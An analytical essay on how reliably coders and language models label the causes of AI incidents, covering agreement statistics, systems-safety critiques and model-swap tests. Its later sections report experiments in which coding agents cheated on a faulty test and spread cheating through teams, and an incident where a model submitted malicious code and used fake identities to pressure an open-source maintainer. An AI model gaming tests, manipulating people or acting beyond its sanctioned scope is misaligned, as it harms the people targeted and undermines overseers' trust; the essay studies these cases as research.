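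In its June 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative measured how often each of eight language models matched human reviewers' consensus labels for 10 incidents. The incidents included one from each of the Repository's seven domains and three more from the most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the incident reports independently, following the same instructions as the models and using no outside knowledge. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating.

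Each incident needed labels for entity, intent and timing, which made 30 causal ratings in total. All eight models matched the consensus on these ratings more often than the two reviewers had matched each other, and the Initiative says the models did so "comfortably". It concludes that the Causal Taxonomy was the easiest of the five classification tasks for the models.

A model can comfortably beat the reviewers' level of agreement because it performs well or because the reviewers often disagreed. They must have disagreed on at least one of the 30 ratings, since otherwise no model could have beaten them. The Initiative suggests that the models struggled with another task, assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act, partly because the reviewers agreed relatively well on it. By the same reasoning, poor agreement between the reviewers on causes would make the Causal Taxonomy look easy for models.

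According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*, the tool agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and an article on this is forthcoming. The Initiative's main page on the tracker says that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed". The pilot is consistent with both statements, since it supports the first but covered only 10 incidents, too few for systematic validation. The Initiative plans a larger study.

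### What a percentage leaves out

For the causal labels, the pilot measured percentage agreement, which is the share of items that two coders label identically. Some of that agreement is luck. Kappa corrects for it by comparing the observed agreement, P<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, P<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

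As an illustration, suppose that two coders label the Repository's risks, and each uses "AI" for 42%, "human" for 38% and "other" for 20%. If they chose at random in these proportions, they would agree on

0.42² + 0.38² + 0.20² ≈ 0.36

or 36% of the risks. If they actually agreed on 70% (an invented figure), kappa would be (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.53. The scale that the Initiative uses calls this "moderate".

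The same 70% would be less impressive for incidents, because coders agree by chance more often when they use one label much more than the other. In the AI Incident Database, 71% of incidents have the "AI" label and 28% the "human" label, so two coders choosing at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time. Kappa would be only about 0.28, which counts as "fair". The table applies the same calculation to the other labels and shows how much agreement each would need for a kappa of 0.80, about where the scale's highest band begins.

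| Label | Split between levels | Agreement by chance | Agreement needed for a kappa of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, Repository risks | 42 / 38 / 20 | 36% | 87% |
| Intent, Repository risks | 35 / 35 / 30 | 34% | 87% |
| Timing, Repository risks | 13 / 62 / 25 | 46% | 89% |
| Entity, incidents | 71 / 28 / 1 | 58% | 92% |
| Timing, incidents | 98 / 2 | 96% | 99% |

The last row uses the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, which classifies only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment. Two coders who each choose "post-deployment" 98% of the time will agree on timing for about 96% of incidents by chance alone.

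This matters for the pilot, which pools the three causal labels into one score. Suppose the reviewers agreed on timing for all 10 incidents, on intent for 9 and on entity for only 5. Their pooled score would be 24 out of 30, or 80%, even though they agreed on entity slightly less often than if they had chosen labels at random in the database's proportions. The pilot's executive summary describes the Causal Taxonomy as covering the stage of the AI lifecycle and whether the harm was intentional, but doesn't mention the entity label.

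A separate entity score from 10 incidents would still be imprecise. If the reviewers agreed on 7 of them, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The Initiative makes a similar point about the tasks with one rating per incident, where reclassifying one incident moves the score by 10 percentage points.

For tasks with ordered levels, the pilot also used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the two reviewers was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on EU AI Act risk levels. They disagreed this much despite reading the same reports and following the same instructions, so disagreement about causes would not be surprising either.

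### Is a model as reliable as a reviewer?

The pilot counts a model as meeting the human baseline if it matches the consensus at least as often as the reviewers matched each other. But the reviewers themselves match the consensus more often than they match each other. Suppose they agree on 70% of items, and on the remaining 30% their discussion always ends with one of their two original labels. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on all of the first group and, on average, half of the second:

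0.70 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.85

In this example, a model that matches the consensus 75% of the time beats the 70% baseline but matches the consensus less often than the average reviewer does.

The figure of 85% overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because they helped to write the consensus. It would be fairer to compare the model with a third reviewer of equal skill who took no part in the discussion. If the discussion settled disagreements at random, the third reviewer would match the consensus about 70% of the time. If it always settled them correctly, the figure would be about 79%, assuming two possible labels and independent mistakes. A baseline of 70% is therefore fair only if the discussion did not improve the labels, and in that case the consensus is a poor standard for judging the model. Comparing each model with each reviewer's original labels would avoid the problem.

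The EU AI Act ratings have another weakness, which the causal ratings avoid because their instructions did not need revising. After the models did badly on the EU AI Act ratings, the Initiative had one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, read the reasoning behind the errors and propose clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 met the human baseline on the same 10 incidents. Because those incidents prompted the changes, the result probably overstates how well the model will do on new ones. The Initiative plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports a similar retest, in which kappa rose to 0.97 after researchers refined a prompt for identifying the work tasks involved in AI incidents and applied it again to the same 100 incidents.

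The pilot also ran each model three times on every incident. Across the five tasks, Opus 4.6 repeated its own ratings 94% of the time and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, did so 69% of the time. Labels that change between runs are a good reason not to use a model, but consistent labels are much weaker evidence in its favour, because a model that labelled every chatbot incident "AI" regardless of what happened would be perfectly consistent.

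Language models did worse in another test. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy for AI security incidents, and three of them used it to tag five incidents. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two coders share divided by the number that either of them used. The average was 0.71 between human coders but about 0.55 between ChatGPT and the humans, so the researchers recommend using language models only to support human coders. The index does not correct for chance, and five incidents are even fewer than ten, but the result is a reason not to generalise from the pilot to other models and taxonomies.

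### Where coders agree more and less

The study closest to the causal labels is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on harm to children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents and gave each one a primary "failure mode", the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. The mechanism could be technical, organisational or in how people used the system. Before resolving disagreements, they measured agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

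Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, so the coders agreed slightly less about how a harm came about than about what the harm was. By Krippendorff's usual thresholds, researchers can draw firm conclusions above 0.80 and only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. The alpha for failure mode is at the bottom of that range, and Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on the failure modes as provisional.

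The distinction between improper and malicious use, which depends on what the user intended, was among those their coders agreed on least. The MIT scheme would usually label the entity "human" in both cases, so this disagreement would show up in the intent label instead of the entity label. Broad categories can therefore raise agreement without making coders any better at establishing what happened.

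Agreement was much higher in a study of technical failures at Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents in a service that runs language models for customers. Engineers assigned each incident to one of four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) or operations. When 31 of the incidents were labelled again, about 90% of the labels matched, with a kappa of 0.89 and a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. Given how often the engineers used each category, that kappa probably corresponds to 29 matches out of 31.

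Several things made this task easier. The engineers had logs, dashboards and detailed reports written after each incident, whereas the tracker's coders have mostly news stories. The engineers also had a rulebook that listed concrete problems under each category, such as memory leaks under the inference engine. Two raters had tested a draft on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it where they disagreed. The engineers were choosing between parts of one service, all run by the same company, so they never had to weigh a software fault against a user's carelessness or a manager's budget.

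Concrete definitions seem to help even without such detailed records. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 cases in which language models had wrongly judged whether an AI agent completed a task on a phone. They agreed on the root cause in 29 (kappa = 0.957), which the researchers attribute to categories that describe concrete, observable behaviour. The raters also saw everything the agent had done and the correct outcome. "Caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" is much less observable, because a coder has to decide what counts as a decision and which of several decisions mattered most.

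These comparisons are only suggestive because the studies differ in their coders, categories and measures. Nobody has given the same coders the same incidents and varied only the definitions or only the amount of information.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Coders may disagree about a cause because the reports are thin. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, write that public reports often omit technical details, and that even the company running the system lacks some facts, for example because nobody kept the logs. In particular, they think it may be impossible to find out whether the harm would have happened without the AI system's behaviour. Mylius also traced some of the widest gaps between the tool's severity ratings and human ones to sparse or inconsistent reports. If missing information is the problem, coders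 should agree more when reports are longer.

Coders may also read the definitions differently. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, developed a taxonomy of AI harms for the AI Incident Database and repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures to make annotators more consistent. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences. In the study of security incidents, coders disagreed most about harm, and two of the three had much less background in classifying it. Bieringer and colleagues take this as a sign that coders need guidelines. Better definitions and training should reduce such disagreements.

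The remaining possibility is that the harm had several causes. Two coders can then agree on every fact, as they could about the Tempe crash, and still choose different entity labels. More information would not resolve this. A stricter definition could, but only by telling coders which cause to choose. Coders can label joint causes "Other", although that label also covers vague descriptions. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) removes that option. It classifies incidents from multilingual news by entity, intent and timing, with two levels each, which makes eight causal types. A coder who believes that a person and a system both caused the harm must pick one, and a second coder with the same belief may pick the other.

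The pilot report attributes the reviewers' disagreements to differences in experience, incomplete reports and the judgement that the taxonomies require, but it does not estimate how much each contributed. A larger study could separate them by asking coders to list every contributing cause before choosing the main one. If their lists differ, the likely problem is the evidence or the definitions, but if only their choices differ, they agree about what happened and disagree about which cause to select. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) already produces some of the material for such a study, having added a diagram of potential causes for each incident in June 2025, along with ambiguities and alternative interpretations. Researchers could check whether human reviewers disagree more often on incidents where the tracker finds several plausible causes.

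### Agreement on the wrong label

High agreement would not show that the labels are correct. When a Microsoft incident had several contributing causes, the engineers chose the one that appeared earliest in the written summary. This rule is good for reliability because anyone can follow it. But if a different cause had appeared first in the summary, the engineers would have agreed just as well on that one.

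Coders can agree perfectly while knowing that a case is ambiguous. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta and the paper's author independently sorted 20 incidents into classes of failure. They agreed on all 20 (kappa = 1.00), but the engineer flagged four as structurally ambiguous. In some of these, a model had invented legal advice or citations, which could count as hallucination or, because of the consequences, as legal liability. The author reasonably takes the result as evidence that experts can apply the classes consistently, but the final labels alone don't show that any of the cases were difficult.

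Two coders can agree completely on the cause of an incident and still leave out the factor that made it serious. In one of the children's incidents, at a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the primary failure as the system's lack of reliability. They also note that no human had to confirm the detection before the armed response, and they say that the error was ordinary and the escalation procedure made it severe. Their rule was to choose the failure closest to the harm, and the missing check is arguably closer than the false detection.

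A label can also stay the same while the explanation behind it changes. The day after the Tempe crash, coders who read the police chief's remarks might have agreed on "human", meaning the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who the chief said had come out of the shadows. After the NTSB published its findings, they might again have agreed on "human", but meant the operator. A database would record perfect agreement both times and no change in the cause.

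How much agreement between coders proves depends on what the label means. If "AI" means that a text presents the AI as the main cause, all the evidence is in the text, and agreement between careful readers is good evidence that the label is right. If it means that the AI did cause the harm, agreement adds little, because readers of the same news story share its omissions and mistakes. Language models may also share mistakes because their training is similar. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into types of security weakness and treats their agreement as a signal of confidence. This is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but it can't detect an error that all three models make.

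Shared errors matter more than random ones for trends in the labels. Suppose the true share of human-caused incidents rises from 30% to 50%, and a coder mislabels a random 15% of incidents in each direction. These errors pull the measured share towards 50%, so it rises only from 36% to 50%. Random errors at a constant rate make a trend look smaller, and they could not by themselves produce the yearly rise in human-caused incidents that the tracker reports. An error tied to one kind of incident could produce such a rise. For example, if the model labelled all deepfakes "human", including those where missing safeguards were arguably the main cause, the human share would rise as deepfakes became more common.

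To detect errors of this kind, researchers have to compare the labels with evidence from outside the reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues) did this for a different question. It used only the AI Incident Database to divide the history of autonomous vehicle incidents into phases, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak, and compared the result with data that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.062). To test the entity label in a similar way, coders could label accidents from early news reports and then compare their labels with the findings of official investigators. The coding rules would first have to specify which of the several causes identified by investigators counts as the main one.

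## Does a systems view of accidents make the question meaningless?

Many engineers who study accidents hold that harm arises from a whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. Clearer definitions and fuller reports might help coders agree on the cause of an incident, but these engineers would say the coders were still answering a bad question.

### The case against naming a cause

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that, in a systems view, talking about "the cause or causes of an accident makes no sense."

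One of her reasons is that organisations drift towards danger. Under pressure to save money, managers and workers each make small adjustments that seem sensible at the time, and safety margins shrink until almost any disturbance can lead to a loss. When a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas in 1984, its refrigeration, flare tower, gas scrubber, alarms and water curtain were all out of action. These faults had common origins that went back a long way, though they look like a coincidence to someone who examines only that night. Leveson concludes that the events immediately before such a loss hardly matter, because if they hadn't happened, something else would have led to a loss.

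Leveson also argues that there is usually no objective way to pick out one contributing factor over the others. Investigators who want to assign blame tend to trace events backwards until they reach someone suitable. In studies she reviews, people high in an organisation tended to blame workers for accidents, while people lower down tended to blame the organisation. Investigators also mostly attributed near misses to technical problems, but more often blamed operators when similar events ended in a loss. If coders do the same, they could apply the label "AI" when nobody is hurt but not when somebody is, even if the machine behaved identically both times.

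Leveson also does not think that ranking causes helps prevent accidents. She follows the injury researcher William Haddon, who thought people should choose the safety measures that would prevent the most future harm, rather than those that address the most important causes.

Leveson's argument from drift proves less than she claims, because it changes the effect being explained. If Uber's test programme would eventually have killed someone anyway, the perception failure in Tempe was not necessary for *a* death, but it may still have been necessary for Elaine Herzberg's. Leveson also still uses the word "cause" and names falling foam as the proximate cause of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Her more defensible claim is that nothing in an accident marks one of its causes as the main one, which the equations for the Tempe crash also implied.

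### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an earlier version of the systems view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that he considered two properties of a system:

- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or can't immediately understand.
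- Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes many others, which leaves little time to step in.

In a system with both properties, small independent failures can combine unpredictably and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built. He thought extra safety devices often make matters worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for additional safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

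Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and procedures. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that they have time to correct a mistake.

The Fermi accident is a poor argument against naming causes. It is true but incomplete to say that the zirconium blocked the coolant, because this leaves out why the zirconium was there. An engineer who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know both what blocked the coolant and how it got there.

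### How STAMP describes an accident

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* presents Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A *safety constraint* is a condition that must always hold, such as a limit on the pressure in a chemical reactor. A *controller* enforces the constraint by issuing *control actions*, such as opening a valve. It chooses these actions using a *process model*, its picture of the reactor's current state, which *feedback* from sensors keeps up to date. An accident happens when the interactions among these parts violate the constraint.

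The engineer John Thomas (2013) lists four ways control can become hazardous. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Often the underlying problem is a process model that doesn't match reality.

Thomas (2018) illustrates this with an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993. To prevent the aircraft from braking in the air, its software waited for signs that the wheels were on the ground, including a load of at least 6.3 tons. The runway was wet and the wheels hydroplaned, so the software treated the aircraft as still flying. It delayed the wheel brakes by four seconds and reverse thrust by nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

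The Warsaw software did what its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* says that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed. An investigator who looked only for a broken part would find nothing to blame in the machine. With STAMP, an investigator can say that the software gave the braking command too late because its designers had chosen an unsuitable threshold.

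Each controller is itself controlled. For example, managers control operators through procedures and budgets, and Leveson and Stephanopoulos extend the constraints up to regulators, insurers and legislators. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) distinguishes three levels of cause: the events that led directly to a loss, the conditions that produced those events, and the systemic factors that allowed the conditions. A missed alarm belongs to the middle level and production pressure to the highest. Leveson expects changes at the highest level to prevent the most accidents, because the same systemic factors contribute to many different losses.

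### A control structure for an AI agent

Analysts can also use STAMP before anything goes wrong. Thomas (2020) teaches a procedure in which they decide which losses to prevent, draw the control structure, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each might happen.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its customer database. The loss to prevent is the permanent destruction of customers' records, and the safety constraint is that nobody deletes a record until a complete backup exists. The table outlines a control structure for this case.

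| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Possible unsafe action, and the mistaken process model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets rules, inspects, fines | Incident reports, audits | Does not require reports of near misses, because it assumes companies will share them |
| Developer of the model | Trains, releases and updates it | Test results, complaints | Releases a version that sometimes skips checks, because it assumes customers will add their own |
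| Company deploying the agent | Sets permissions and instructions | Activity logs, staff reports | Allows deletion from the live database, because it assumes the agent works on a copy |
| Employee using the agent | Makes requests, approves plans | The agent's summaries | Approves a deletion, because the summary mentions a backup |
| AI agent | Sends commands to the database | Error messages, status reports | Deletes records before the backup finishes, because it treats the backup as complete |

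Imagine that all five unsafe actions happen and the records are lost. The agent's command was unsafe because it came too early. To find out why, an analyst would check what feedback the agent received. If the backup tool wrongly reported that it had finished, a careful human would probably have made the same mistake, and engineers should repair the tool. If the tool reported that it was still running and the agent deleted the records anyway, the fault lies in how the agent used its feedback, and the developer may need to retrain it. In both cases, the deploying company contributed by granting permission.

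Leveson states that a controller "might be a human or automation", so STAMP allows an analyst to name the AI, but this is difficult in practice. Airbus engineers could find the threshold of 6.3 tons in the software's design, but no line of code records what a language model takes to be true about a backup. Analysts have to infer it from the agent's messages and behaviour.

### Old disasters and new systems

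Critics of AI safety research have used past accidents to argue that the field pays too much attention to the machine. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared real cases with three categories from an influential 2016 taxonomy, which sorts accidents by where in the technical design process something went wrong.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the dangers of letting a system learn by exploring with the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The Tesla's software did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the car neither braked nor warned its driver. Investigators named the driver's overreliance on automation among the causes and found that Tesla's monitoring of drivers' contact with the steering wheel did not keep them engaged. For harmful side effects, Raji and Dobbe cite a lawsuit over private viewing records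 that Netflix exposed through a contest to improve its recommendations. This harm came from how the company developed the recommender, not from anything the recommender did.

Their example of oversight problems is IBM's Watson, in which a Texas cancer centre invested $62 million over five years. Watson drew on medical guidelines and journal articles instead of patients' records. When regulators approved an important new cancer drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines. Watson would not have changed its recommendations based on four cases.

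Raji and Dobbe infer that AI failures in the real world are "inherently systematic" and not contained in any technical artefact. Two of their examples support this less well than they suggest. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and traced the contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture, but Raji and Dobbe write that the board declared the culture the official cause. In the Watson example, people chose what the system learned from, but its inability to respond to a few decisive cases was a property of the system, and a different design might not have had it.

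In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies.

| Lesson | Main examples | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
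| Other incentives override safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Constant haste uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies race to release new models |
| Bad news does not reach the top | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe components can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl, cybersecurity incidents | Filters and certificates replace oversight of the whole system |
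| Designers push responsibility onto operators | Tempe, Air France 447, Chernobyl | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

The 737 MAX also shows that a component that is safe in one system may not be safe in another. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the 737, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, which led to fatal crashes. Kroll and colleagues reason that a model can likewise do well on every test of bias or alignment and still be part of a dangerous arrangement. They therefore reject questions about risk "from AI" as such.

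Kroll and colleagues' examples are good evidence that haste, bad incentives and silence *can* contribute to disasters. They can't show how often this happens, because the study started from disasters and did not compare them with equally hasty organisations that had none. The examples also don't show that components are unimportant. The warnings that NASA's managers ignored before *Challenger* exploded were about a particular rubber seal in cold weather.

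### When a person takes the blame

People who object to the label "AI" often fear that it lets companies shift blame to a machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite error, in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure of a larger system, even if the operator had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

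Kroll and colleagues apply Elish's idea to Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide although the driving system had also failed. Elish discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. She argues that the main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, and that nobody had certified this interaction. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. Kroll and colleagues expect something similar in hospitals, where a nurse who fails to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines may be blamed for it.

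The operator closest to an accident is not always a scapegoat. In Tempe, the operator was watching television, and an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Defending an operator as a "moral crumple zone" requires evidence that the person lacked the time, information or authority to prevent the harm. The dullness of supervising a reliable machine is some evidence of this, but the operator may still have been careless.

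Elish's argument means that coders using a taxonomy can't correct the error by choosing "human" more often. If a coder labels the hospital case "human" because the nurse missed the warning, the record omits both the chatbot and the managers who made her responsible for checking it.

### The same model in a different team

Two experiments from November 2026 held the model behind AI agents constant and changed the setup around it, which researchers can't do with a past accident like Chernobyl because they can't rerun it under different management.

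In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, typically by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

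Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and marked it "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also led many to cheat, even without an example to copy. Of the agents working alone with this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

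Rejecting cheats had a limited effect. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows agents a method that works. The second explanation would account for agents copying rejected code.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network and the rest arose on their own.

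The models' weights did not change between conditions, so the arrangement must explain these differences. But the model also mattered. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

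In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, one as project manager and eight as coders. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals were incompatible, because catching 95% of the 28 cases among 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brought the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

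Teams' programs usually caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it endangered patients and tried to fix it. When they controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap between teams and single agents shrank by 84%. That figure is suggestive but not conclusive, because they did not assign the behaviours at random and the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome.

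Changing the team gives more direct evidence. When the project manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to edit any file, the share of cases the programs caught was about 26 points higher on average than for ordinary teams. Adding a written safety specification raised the improvement to 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for just one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

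If a hospital used one of these programs and it missed a case of sepsis, a coder would probably choose "AI" as the cause. That label would be true, but it wouldn't show that the same model might have written a safer program alone or in a team with a safety lead. It also wouldn't show that people decide how to organise such teams.

### Which labels survive the objection?

Slattery and colleagues accept much of the criticism. Citing Leveson's book, they write that assigning risks to human or AI sources simplifies a reality in which many risks emerge from interactions between the two. They add that the taxonomies they reviewed rarely theorised these interactions. This is a fair defence of using the labels to record what other authors wrote, but a weaker defence of applying them to incidents. They also concede only part of the objection, because Leveson's control structures include budgets, procedures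 and regulators, which an interaction between "a human" and "an AI" does not describe.

A better defence of simple labels is that systems analysis takes a lot of work. The NTSB spent 20 months on the Tempe crash and had the vehicle's data, video of the operator and access to Uber's managers. The AI Incident Tracker relies mostly on news reports, which contain little about permissions, feedback or supervision, so a control structure based on them would be largely guesswork. Kroll and colleagues also warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for proof of safety. The work involved in systems analysis is a good reason to keep labels short, but not to make them exclusive, because recording two contributors takes hardly more effort than recording one.

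Leveson's systems analysis doesn't excuse anyone, because she treats blame as a legal and moral matter separate from engineering. A company could still use systems language to argue that nobody has to answer for a harm the whole system caused. Leveson also lists diffused responsibility and authority among the contributors to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Making somebody answerable in advance, like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, can be part of a safer arrangement. But the safety lead doesn't necessarily deserve all the blame if the program still misses a patient.

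The objection therefore defeats exclusive labels, at least when people read them as claims about what happened. If both people and an AI were necessary contributors to an accident, labelling the cause "AI" or "human" is false if the label is meant to exclude the other. But a taxonomy can still name the AI as one contributor. "The agent deleted the records although the status report showed that the backup was still running" is either true or false, whatever the company and the employee did. That statement is also more useful than the label "AI", because it identifies a behaviour that the developer could try to change. It doesn't establish how much the harm depended on that particular model, since another agent with the same permissions and instructions might have deleted the records too.

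## What evidence would show that the AI itself made the difference?

The company whose agent deleted its customer records could test whether another agent would have done the same by restoring the database and giving a different model the same request and permissions. If the new model waits for the backup to finish, the choice of model made a difference. Experiments like this make the best case for naming the AI as a cause, and the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation explains why.

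### Causes as things people can change

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argues that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. The intervention must set X regardless of what would normally determine it, affect Y only through X, and not coincide with anything else that affects Y. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the reading does not cause the storm.

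Like the but-for test, this account admits a great many causes. In *Causation in Biology* (2010), Woodward describes two features that make some causes more useful to know about than others:

- **Stability:** the effect still depends on the cause when the background circumstances change. A shot through the heart kills almost anywhere. By contrast, the philosopher David Lewis imagined writing a reference letter that gets someone a job, which alters where other people work, whom they marry and which children are born. Those births depend on the letter, but many small changes along the way would have broken the connection.
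- **Specificity:** different settings of the cause produce different versions of the effect. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but only the dial selects the station.

An AI agent's internet access is like the power switch. The agent needs it to reach anyone outside, but access doesn't determine what the agent does once connected. The model is more like the dial if different models respond differently to the same difficult task, for example if one asks for help, another gives up and a third attacks a stranger. If every model attacks the stranger, the choice of model explains very little.

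### The model-swap test

These ideas suggest a practical test with two parts:

1. Hold the task, permissions, instructions and users fixed, and replace the model. Run each model many times, because its behaviour varies from run to run. If the rate of harmful conduct changes, the model makes a difference in that setting.
2. Hold the model fixed and vary the rest, such as its instructions, its access or the people it works with. If the harmful conduct continues, the model's contribution is stable. If it stops when one permission changes, that permission makes a difference too.

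An investigator would have to vary both the model and its permissions to discover that both mattered. The experiments with teams of agents in the last section mostly varied their surroundings.

Replacing one model with another rarely isolates a single cause, because two models differ in many ways at once. A model may do no harm because it isn't capable enough to work out how, or because it picks up signs that it is being tested. Investigators therefore need to know why a model's rate of harm is low before they credit it with good conduct.

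### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

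The runs are a rough test of swapping one model for another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models had none in 44 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, so these conditions alone can't explain why Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions more often than the others.

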